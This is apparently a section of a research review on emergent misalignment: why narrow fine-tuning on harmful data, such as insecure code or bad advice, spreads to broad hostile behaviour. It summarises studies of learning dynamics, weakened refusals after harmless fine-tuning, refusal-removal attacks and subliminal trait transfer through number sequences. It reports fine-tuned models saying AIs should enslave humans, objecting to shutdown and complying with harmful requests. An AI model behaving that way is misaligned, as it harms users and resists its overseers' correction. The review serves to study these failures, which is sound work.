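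The toy model also connects this view with the previous one, because preferring the smaller weight change means preferring the solution that spreads through the shared feature. To be harmful only about medicine, the model would have to keep a at zero and raise b to 6.8, which is a weight change of size 6.8, compared with 4.8 for the broad solution.

### The rule for language models

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out the version for language models, which choose among a whole vocabulary of tokens. It splits the change into three factors:

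change in log p(· | x′) ≈ −h A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the gap between the model's current probabilities for the training prompt and the target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. K measures how similarly the network processes the two prompts, by comparing how each weight affects the model's scores for them. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that it applies directly only to the first token of an answer. For a full answer, the effects of all the training tokens on each token of the new answer have to be added up.

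Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After a training step on a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but its answer for a 0 hardly changes. This confusion fades as training goes on, presumably because the data also contain correctly labelled nines. Fine-tuning data usually lack such corrective examples. For instance, a dataset of six thousand insecure programs contains no good answers to questions about dinner parties, so nothing in it reverses the change in how the model answers them.

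Ren and Sutherland propose that the same process explains some of the false statements a model makes after fine-tuning, since the model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the answer to question B. They also found that the network can treat two texts written by the same language model as very similar even if the texts are unrelated.

Predicting the effect of many steps requires an assumption about K, and Ren assumes that the ranking of similarities stays roughly the same during training. The prompts most affected by the first step would then remain the most affected later. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it applies the formula to alignment. The evidence it cites comes from short runs of full-weight training on base models, so the assumption is less certain for long runs or for LoRA.

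**Lowering an answer.** Some training methods push answers down as well as up. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down an answer that is already improbable has an odd result, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible answers have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and a step of size 1 on the scores pushes down the last one. The formula raises the score of each other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the favourite gains most:

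| | Favourite | Second | Third | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| After | 79% | 18% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The second and third answers lose probability even though nobody trained against them. If the preferred answer is one of these, it can become less likely too, as happens when DPO runs for too long. So training a model not to say something strengthens whatever it was already most likely to say, which isn't necessarily the opposite.

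### Distance from the training data

If change spreads by similarity, answers to the questions most similar to the training data should change most. Li and colleagues tested this on 12 pairings of a model with a harmful training set, using six models in all. They took 2,000 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. To remove prompts that leave no opportunity for harm, they kept only the 822 that a small model, instructed to be evil, had given a clearly harmful answer.

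For each prompt, the researchers recorded the starting model's activations at the last token and measured their cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from the average over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model, and GPT-5.4 scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance, put them into bins of at most 20 and averaged the scores in each bin.

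After fine-tuning, the mean rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, so more distant prompts generally received less harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the link isn't just due to some prompts getting harmful answers from any model.

Several choices in the analysis probably make the correlation look stronger than it is. Averaging within bins hides the differences between individual prompts. The figure uses whichever layer gave the best result for each model, although the correlation was negative across many layers. The correlation changed sign for Gemma trained on insecure code when straight-line distance was used instead of cosine distance, because the length of Gemma's activations varies so much that it dominates that distance.

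The judge's reliability is also a weakness. Its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with human ratings of 200 answers, and about the same with two other judge models. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of reliability, but it leaves a lot of disagreement. Random errors would weaken the correlation with distance, but errors that depend on the type of prompt could create a false one. The near-zero correlation before training makes this less likely.

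Similarity to the training data may also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. "What should I do about my debts?" leaves more room for a harmful answer than "Translate this sentence". For the medical, financial and sports data, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, the most similar prompts were also the most open-ended. A model with a general tendency to harm would do the most harm on those prompts, whatever it had been trained on. The near-zero correlation before training doesn't rule this out, because a harmless model has no such tendency. The insecure-code data are better evidence that change spreads to similar prompts, because similarity to them was not strongly linked to open-endedness.

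*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reached a compatible result with a different method, using two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The prompts' activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards. The paper also measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay within the main directions of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how closely the test prompt's activations moved in step with those of the training prompts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts' main directions accounted for only 26%.

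Distance works less well for small changes to a prompt. When Li and colleagues reworded a question or added random tokens to it, the harmfulness of the answers changed, but distance hardly predicted how, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. The measure can separate a question about debts from a translation request, but it may be too crude to separate two versions of the same question.

### Subject, task and format

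Two prompts can be similar in subject or in task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated these two kinds of similarity. They wrote prompts on medicine, finance and sport, with four tasks for each subject: giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising. They trained a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12.

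Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring was usually more harmful when it tutored people about finance than when it summarised medical texts. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. This helps explain why training on bad medical advice affects answers on so many other subjects, since most of the usual test questions also ask for advice or opinions.

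Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language, using a small model trained from scratch. Each task in this language has two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item of a sequence. They trained the model to give one kind of answer everywhere, then the other kind for a single task on a single subject. The switch spread to other tasks and subjects, and again similarity of task mattered more than similarity of subject. Neither kind of answer is harmful, and the language doesn't depict any characters, so at least some of this spreading can happen without anything like a persona. Large models trained on human text may still use one.

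They also trained the misaligned models on good answers from one combination at a time. This removed nearly all the misalignment, no matter which task the good answers came from. That result is harder to explain with the gradient rule, because the inner product is the same in both directions. If training on harmful tutoring has little effect on summaries, training on good summaries should have little effect on tutoring. Perhaps the misaligned models were still so close to behaving well that even a small effect was enough to restore the good behaviour.

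The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote advice and chat data as code, and insecure code as chat. For example, they turned a template for a program that checks web addresses into a question about how to check them. Averaged over models and datasets, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than the chat versions with the same content.

The similarity view easily explains this, because the test questions are chat questions. It also fits two of Betley's results. Models trained on number sequences were misaligned mainly when a question looked like the training data, and misalignment returned after inoculation when a question involved Python. But the rewriting may also have made the bad advice harder to recognise as advice. A better test would also put the questions in code format. If the similarity view is right, the models trained on code should be the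 more harmful ones on those questions.

### Models told to be evil

If fine-tuning simply made a model evil, its harmfulness might vary with a prompt's distance from the training data in the same way as that of a model told to be evil. Li and colleagues compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models before this fine-tuning, either instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. They used all 2,000 Chatbot Arena prompts rather than the subset of 822, because they had used an evil instruction to select that subset.

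| Correlation of harmfulness with distance from the insecure code | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |
| Average harmfulness (0–100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

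Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. The averages support this conclusion, but Olmo's result doesn't, because its correlation was the same after an evil instruction as after fine-tuning. The other three models vary so much that the average of −0.08 describes only Qwen3.5 well.

The positive correlations in the last column may support the similarity view. The distances in the table are from the insecure code, but the model with eight examples was given answers to ordinary chat questions instead. Prompts far from code are probably closer to those answers. Measuring distance from the eight examples would show whether harm spreads by similarity in that model too.

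The comparison counts against one version of the persona view, in which the model adopts the same harmful persona everywhere. It counts less against the version in which training examples are evidence about who is speaking in a given context. On that version, insecure code is stronger evidence about who answers requests for code than about who answers requests for a poem, so harmfulness should also fall as prompts become less similar to the training examples.

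### Overlapping features and shared tokens

One more specific reason researchers have proposed for why two very different prompts might count as similar is that features overlap. A network represents far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. If the directions for "insecure code" and "cruelty" have a cosine similarity of 0.2, then raising the first by 10 units also raises the second by 2. Minegishi and colleagues used this idea to explain emergent misalignment in 2026. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they compared the training data with a harmful direction and confirmed that a shared geometry pushes the model's answers towards harm.

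Another proposal is that fine-tuning may attach the new behaviour to tokens that all prompts share. Every conversation with a chat model contains the same markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and often the same system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Behaviour attached to these tokens could then appear in conversations about any topic. Jiachen Zhao and several colleagues call this the piggyback hypothesis.

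In the toy model, adding a third feature that is present in every prompt makes the change spread further. When the trained question reaches a 90% chance of a harmful answer, the investment question now reaches 48%, up from 23%. The translation request, which shares only this third feature with the training data, goes from 1% to 9%.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested where in a model's processing fine-tuning changes its behaviour. For each token in a text, every attention layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Loos and Eberle ran a fine-tuned model and its starting model on the same prompt and swapped keys and values between them. If the starting model then behaves like the fine-tuned one, the change must lie in how the fine-tuned model processed the prompt, not in how it selects output words.

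Researchers gave starting models the stored numbers from their fine-tuned versions, testing 12 kinds of fine-tuning on three models of up to eight billion parameters. Habits such as answering in German mostly carried over, and so did misalignment to a large extent, but skills such as extracting data into a fixed format generally didn't. A Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The starting model gave none on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's stored numbers for the prompt and the answer so far. Giving the fine-tuned model the starting model's numbers removed most of the new habits.

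Most of the effect came from a few positions that held the same tokens in every training example: parts of the system prompt, the turn markers and especially the last token before the answer. The last token's importance isn't surprising, because information about the whole prompt collects there. The system prompt's role is more informative, because the system prompt comes before the question and these models process text from left to right, so a change in how the model processes it is exactly the same for every question. For several kinds of training, including on risky financial advice and extreme sports, Loos and Eberle moved the answers towards the fine-tuned model's by swapping the system prompt alone.

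These results come mainly from LoRA at one learning rate. With higher rates or full-weight training, the fine-tuned models depended less on the stored numbers, so shared tokens may not be the main way change spreads in those cases.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the piggyback paper's first author, later connected the piggyback hypothesis with personas. The researchers made 120 fine-tuned models by training Qwen and Llama to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how narrow each behaviour was by how much more often it appeared under the system prompt used in training than under others. Behaviours tended to be narrower when, before training, that prompt had moved the model's activations further from their usual state, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen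 and 0.59 in Llama.

To test this by intervening, they also used ordinary web text to train Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful" system prompt as it does without a system prompt. This brought the activations in the two cases much closer together. When they then trained the model to flatter under the playful prompt, the narrowness of the flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on coding tests, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

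Zhao and colleagues interpret the usual state as a default persona that influences all the others. But their "persona vector" is just the average activation at the last token of the input under a given system prompt. It would measure similarity between contexts equally well if no characters were involved. The experiment shows that closeness to the usual state broadens a side effect, which both views predict.

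### Tracing harmful answers to training examples

Researchers can also check the gradient rule directly by calculating whether the gradients of the training examples point the same way as those of the harmful answers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues did this in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) for 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs, using a compressed form of the gradients in the last four blocks of the network. They took misaligned answers from a Qwen and a Mistral model trained on insecure code, and calculated how often a random insecure program's gradient was closer to the gradients of those answers than a random secure program's was, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

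| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

The fine-tuned models show the expected connection, and in Mistral it is strong. But for the rule to explain the change, the connection must exist when training begins, and at that point it is slight in Qwen and the opposite of what the rule predicts in Mistral. The effect of a slight connection could still add up over 6,000 examples, or the connection could form early in training and spread the change from then on. Measurements during training would show when it appears. So far, these results are better evidence of what a misaligned model is like than of how it became misaligned.

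The evidence is better for a loss of safety after ordinary fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most like those of unsafe answers. They calculated these gradients with a small Qwen model before any fine-tuning on the collection. Three other models trained on the remaining examples were harder to attack. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of one standard attack fell from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the examples that a judge model rated least safe lowered it only to 47.3%.

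Reddy and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues that went in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions. Examples on very different subjects can therefore have similar gradients, and this similarity can greatly affect how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

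Gradients also depend on the particular network. When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers, the figure of 60.4% fell to 24.7%, well below chance. This dependence helps explain subliminal learning, which is hard to explain with the persona view. One copy of a model can pass a liking for owls to another through number sequences because the same weights produce both the numbers and the preference. In a different network, the gradients of those numbers need not point towards a preference for owls.

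### Where a change lands and what it says

Li's distance measure can explain where a change appears, but not why it has the content it has. Betley's insecure-code model and its secure-code control were trained on the same 6,000 requests, so every test question was equally far from both training sets. Yet only the insecure-code model said that AIs should enslave humans. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the training answers set the direction of the change, and the overlap between prompts affects how far it spreads.

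Where a model's behaviour changes doesn't always depend on the training prompts. Askin and colleagues had misaligned models teach other models on harmless prompts, including maths problems. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the students picked up, but the teacher determined which tasks and subjects they did worst on. Distance from the maths problems would therefore have been a poor guide to where the students did worst.

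The full gradient rule does better than distance because it takes the answers into account. It can explain part of the result of the educational control, in which the user asks for insecure code. The push from each example depends on the gap between the model's current probability and the target. If a model would write insecure code 5% of the time unasked and 90% of the time when asked, the gap is 0.95 without the request and 0.10 with it. The request therefore makes the push more than nine times weaker, whatever the model understands about intentions.

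The rule doesn't explain why a security hole and a suggestion to hire a hitman should have similar gradients. The natural answer is that the network represents something they share, such as harm to someone who trusts the assistant. If so, that shared feature explains much of the spread, and the persona view is one account of what the feature is. The bird names raise the same question, since a request for a bird's name resembles a question about recent inventions only if the network also represents the century.

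Similarity could explain almost any result if researchers could decide after training which features two prompts share. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance before training, as Reddy and colleagues did when they filtered Tulu 3. The equivalent measurement for the content of insecure-code models' answers is in the left-hand column of the gradient table, and it shows almost no connection.

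## The view that fine-tuning damages the model

In the explanations so far, a model learns something from the new examples and applies it too widely. A side effect could also come from something the model loses. Fine-tuning changes weights set by earlier training, and if it partly undoes that training, the model may show older or less stable behaviour. It might go back to behaving like a pre-trained model, or it might keep its old views and characters but express them less precisely.

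### Forgetting and weakened refusals

Neural networks trained on one task and then another often lose much of their ability at the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the loss on the second task does not penalize changes to the weights that the first task depends on. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a way to reduce this forgetting.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found something similar in chat models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave both models 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through the harmless data, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The fine-tuned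 models could still do ordinary tasks well. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, but didn't test either.

Later work suggested why safety training in particular might be easy to lose. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes Ji and colleagues' idea of elasticity, which is that fine-tuned models quickly regress because pre-training data dominate what they have learned.

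If a model refuses less because it has forgotten which requests are harmful, its activations should no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of eight chat models. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 138 versions of these models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled had risen by at least ten percentage points.

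At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before fine-tuning in all 138 versions, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of the harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. A probe for request length also got worse at that position in every version, so fine-tuning disturbs that position to some extent whether or not it weakens refusals.

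These models still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction seems less connected to whether they refuse. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The separation is also near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation measured at the end of the request, so they may have forgotten some of the distinction.

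Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase halved the success rate without changing the weights, which would be unlikely if the model had lost the knowledge it needs to refuse.

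The kind of harmless data also matters. In the main experiments by Cao and colleagues, which all used the same number of examples, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, but maths word problems did so in only one of the seven models. Alpaca pairs instructions with direct answers, so perhaps refusals weakened because the models learned to start answering at once, not because they lost something. However, the maths result may depend on the training settings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same maths problems substantially reduced safety in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its refusals in Cao's experiments.

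### Reversion to the pre-trained model

The hostile answers that follow training on insecure code are a different problem from weakened refusals, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that the loss of earlier training explains them too. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the finished assistant and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured how much probability each version gave to an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The probabilities from the insecure-code model and the pre-trained model were similar, and both were much higher than the assistant's. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant gave high probability to words such as "help", while the other two spread probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

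Giordani also subtracted the pre-trained model's average activations from the assistant's to get a direction for alignment. Along this direction, the insecure-code model stayed close to the assistant in early layers and moved towards the pre-trained model in later ones.

A model can move back toward the pre-trained model along one direction and still end up farther from it overall. Suppose the pre-trained model is at (0, 0), the assistant at (1, 0) and the fine-tuned model at (0.5, 3). The fine-tuned model is halfway back along the first axis, but it is about three times as far from the pre-trained model as the assistant is. The activations also came from insecure code, which the model had just learned to write, so they are weaker evidence about its answers to other questions.

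*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared misaligned models with their pre-trained versions more directly. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, all seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the pre-trained model. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation between questions. If fine-tuning simply returned a model to its pre-trained state, the scores should match much more closely and the choice of harmful data should hardly matter, but it did matter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because pre-trained models follow instructions poorly and the researchers had to word the questions differently for them.

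This version of the view also does not easily explain why fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned the pre-trained model that Betley and colleagues used, since that model had no earlier safety training to undo.

One of Giordani's own results also suggests that the model is learning. The same insecure code produced very different gradients depending on whether the user had asked for it for educational purposes. Giordani describes the two sets as opposing, but this may be partly an artefact of subtracting the mean. If the mean was taken over both sets and they are equally large, subtracting it puts their averages on opposite sides of zero even when the original gradients are fairly similar. Still, if the user's stated purpose determines whether an example weakens alignment, the model must be responding to what the example implies, which is hard to describe as just overwriting.

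### Removing refusals in one domain

Researchers can also study loss by removing a behavior on purpose. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, 2026) trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, to stop refusing requests in a single domain. They collected each model's own refusals and trained it to make them less probable. They didn't show it any answers to give instead, so it had no harmful examples to imitate.

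The table gives refusal scores for the Mistral model from their 2025 preprint. The last column gives the scores when the training data also included refusals from the other domains, to protect them.

| Subject of the request | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, others protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
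| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

Removing safety refusals greatly reduced refusals on several other subjects, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point. Removing cybersecurity refusals mostly affected safety refusals. Training the models on answers that complied with the requests had broadly similar effects, so suppressing refusals was enough to cause them. Protecting the other subjects fully restored refusals on cybersecurity but only partly restored them on bias.

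This is good evidence that a narrow loss can spread, but it doesn't explain the hostile answers. Mushtaq and colleagues call the result emergent misalignment, although they measured only whether the models refused. Betley's jailbroken control had also lost its refusals, but it didn't become broadly misaligned in the way the insecure-code models did.

The pattern also fits the view that change spreads to similar prompts. Before the intervention, the Mistral model's activations for safety requests overlapped with those for all the other subjects, while those for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with those for safety. The later weakening of refusals across subjects roughly matched these overlaps.

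### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente propose a subtler kind of damage, persona-model collapse, in which fine-tuning on harmful data weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct and play them consistently.

Their main evidence is the moral questionnaire that their four models answered while role-playing 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. One of its 30 questions asks how far the character agrees that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each version of a model answered every question ten times in each role, giving 30,000 ratings per version.

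Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire that uses ratings from 1 to 5. All four models chose 1 or 5 more often after training on insecure code.

| GPT-4o | Starting model | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ratings, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Extreme ratings, personality questionnaire | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Moral questions with repeated ratings at least four points apart (of 3,000 pairs of character and question) | 0 | 2 | 109 |

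Fine-tuning on harmless code accounts for a good part of the shift on the moral questionnaire but none of the shift on the personality questionnaire. The insecure code therefore seems to cause most of the move to extreme ratings, although the effect of harmless code depends on the questions.

**Repeatability.** The results for consistency are different. The study measures it as

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of the ten ratings for the same character and question).

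R fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. A 75% fall means that repeated ratings vary four times as much as before, and a 60% fall means that they vary 2.5 times as much. So roughly half of the added variation appears even when the training data are harmless.

The size of the jumps differs more clearly. Among the ratings that varied at all, about 70% varied by no more than one point after fine-tuning on secure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 49% to 74% of them, depending on the model, varied by two points or more.

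R is also a very sensitive measure. The models answered at temperature 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely rating. For example, if a model gives one rating a probability of 60% and another 40%, it will choose the first about 98% of the time. Ratings that still vary must have nearly equal probabilities, so a small change in those probabilities can greatly reduce R.

After training on insecure code, none of the four models showed a statistically detectable loss on 228 questions from a general knowledge test. Two of them scored about 2.3 points lower, however, and a test this small could easily miss a real loss of that size. GPT-4o also made no mistakes in 300 attempts at reading numbers from a lookup table, so its extreme ratings don't come from a failure to follow the answer format.

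**Activations.** To look for collapse inside a model, Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3's activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one of a set of independent directions. If ten directions carry equal variance, the ratio is 10, and if one direction carries all of it, the ratio is 1. In the final layer, the insecure-code model's ratio was 10.5% below the starting model's. About seven points of that fall were in excess of the control's change. Averaged over all layers, the excess was only half a point, and the study used one training run for each kind of code.

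"Collapse" may be the wrong word for some of this. If a model could no longer tell characters apart, their average ratings should become more alike, but the differences between characters grew by 70% on average. The insecure-code models seem to still tell characters apart but lose nuance by exaggerating the differences.

Excluding DeepSeek-V3.1 was reasonable, but it also makes the link between harmful content and reduced repeatability look more consistent than it was. That model's repeatability fell by about 35% after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code, so the type of code made no difference.

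The study also tests whether the models have become villains. Three of the starting models played eight toxic characters, including a cruel gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer, and gave low ratings to care and fairness. When the insecure-code versions answered as themselves, they still rated care and fairness highly, and most also raised their ratings for other values, such as authority and purity. Their ratings don't resemble those of any of the eight characters. They could still reflect a general tendency to agree, as with the steered models in the Google study, or a villain pretending to care.

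### Specific opinions and harmless controls

Damage is a natural explanation for answers that become less guarded, less consistent or less nuanced, but it explains specific new opinions much less well. It is hard to see why damage would make a model object to being shut down after training on one dataset and name the telegraph as a recent invention after training on another.

The damage view also doesn't easily explain why fine-tuning on insecure code has a larger effect than fine-tuning on secure code, the harmless control. The two datasets have the same requests and the same number of examples, so they might be expected to overwrite about as much of the model. A defender of the view could reply that insecure code conflicts more with the assistant's earlier training and so undoes more of it. That could explain the larger effect, but not why the model's answers become hostile rather than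 merely worse.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured damage and misalignment separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They also measured coherence and performance on three standard tests of ability. Twelve of the 13 datasets had harmless controls, which caused almost no misalignment.

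Models that lost more coherence did not consistently become more misaligned. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell the most, by 26.5 percentage points, but its overall misalignment score rose less than half as much as that of Ministral-3-14B, whose share fell by 23 points. Gemma-4-31B's average ability didn't fall and its coherence fell by less than one point, yet its deception rate rose 42.5% of the way from its starting value to 100%. At least one kind of misalignment can therefore occur without measurable damage, though damage may still contribute in other models. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of ability, which Domingues and colleagues accept could explain part of its misalignment score.

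Costa and Vicente point out that damage and a change of character can occur together. Training could make a harmful character more likely to answer and also blur the differences between characters. A weakened assistant persona might make it easier for another persona to take over, which would fit the way misaligned models switch between acceptable and hostile answers.

To try to separate the two, they suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each role. If the model still became misaligned with its role-play and activations intact, persona-model collapse would not be necessary for misalignment. If it stayed aligned, the result would be harder to interpret, because the extra training might have stopped the model from learning the harmful character.

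## The view that only word probabilities have moved

In each explanation so far, fine-tuning changes something in the model that then affects many answers. A sceptic can reject them all by arguing that a language model only produces probabilities for the next word. On this view, when a model starts to object to being shut down, its words have changed, but they never expressed an opinion.

### The argument and its two readings

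The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model's only output is a probability for each possible next token.
2. Fine-tuning changes what a model does only by changing these probabilities.
3. A change in the probabilities of words is not a change of opinion, value or preference.
4. So a changed answer does not show that an opinion, value or preference has changed.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, holds a view close to this. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he calls AIs "sequence completion engines, internally hollow" and denies that they have innate preferences or underlying motivations. He objects to Anthropic training Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. He argues that when Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, this is a predictable result of the training and not evidence of anything.

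But Suleyman also warns that a model trained this way would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and might be impossible to control. He is predicting that training a model to make statements about moral status would have a large side effect on its conduct. He seems to deny that a model has an inner life, but not that training it to make a claim can change its behaviour on other subjects. These side effects can be studied without settling whether a model feels anything.

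Premises 1 and 2 are true, but they describe any behaviour a language model could have. One could also describe a voter as having gone from a 30% to a 60% chance of naming a certain party, and this wouldn't tell us whether the voter had changed their mind or misheard the question. Even the persona view is a claim about probabilities:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(character | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, character),

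where the sum runs over all the characters the model can play. A model that worked exactly like this would still output nothing but next-token probabilities. On this general reading, the argument rules out none of the explanations, because they are all attempts to say why so many probabilities moved together.

Premise 3 depends on a stronger claim, which could be called the word-association reading. It holds that fine-tuning has only changed links between words, and that the model has no internal state that it uses to answer many different questions. For example, pre-training text about conscious machines often mentions their fear of being switched off, so making words about being conscious more likely might also make words about that fear more likely.

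This view can be tested. Two models could each object to being shut down, deleted and monitored 20% of the time, model A because it has learned three separate associations and model B because one internal state raises the probability of all three objections. Their answers would look the same, but steering against that state would reduce all three objections in model B, while model A has no such state to steer against.

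Evidence of this kind already exists for insecure code. Subtracting OpenAI's single "toxic persona" feature removed almost all the misaligned answers, which would be surprising if each answer depended on its own separate association. A more general structure of this sort may also exist. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on work by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a "J-space" in a model's intermediate layers, whose contents the model can report. It compares this space to global workspace theory, in which some information in the brain becomes available to many processes at once. A change in such a space could affect many answers, but its existence doesn't show that fine-tuning changes it.

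### Numbers that pass on a liking for owls

The best evidence for the word-association reading is subliminal learning, in which a trait such as a liking for owls transfers from one model to another through number sequences. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), with 10,000 examples per dataset. They told a teacher model which animal was its favourite and discarded any of its answers that contained anything besides numbers and separators. They trained a student model on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction, then asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

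*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) notes that the trait can also pass through computer code and written reasoning. The trait can also be harmful. In the news report *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) describes models that picked up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

No reader could tell from "412, 533, 654" that the model that wrote the numbers likes owls. The transfer also mostly fails between models with different origins, so the link between certain numbers and owls seems to be an accident of one network's weights. If such accidents can change a model's favourite animal, they might also change what it says about being shut down.

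### Tokens that rise together

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an explanation called token entanglement. Just before a model chooses a token, it has summarised the text so far in a list h of a few thousand numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list u of the same length, and its score is the inner product

score = h · u.

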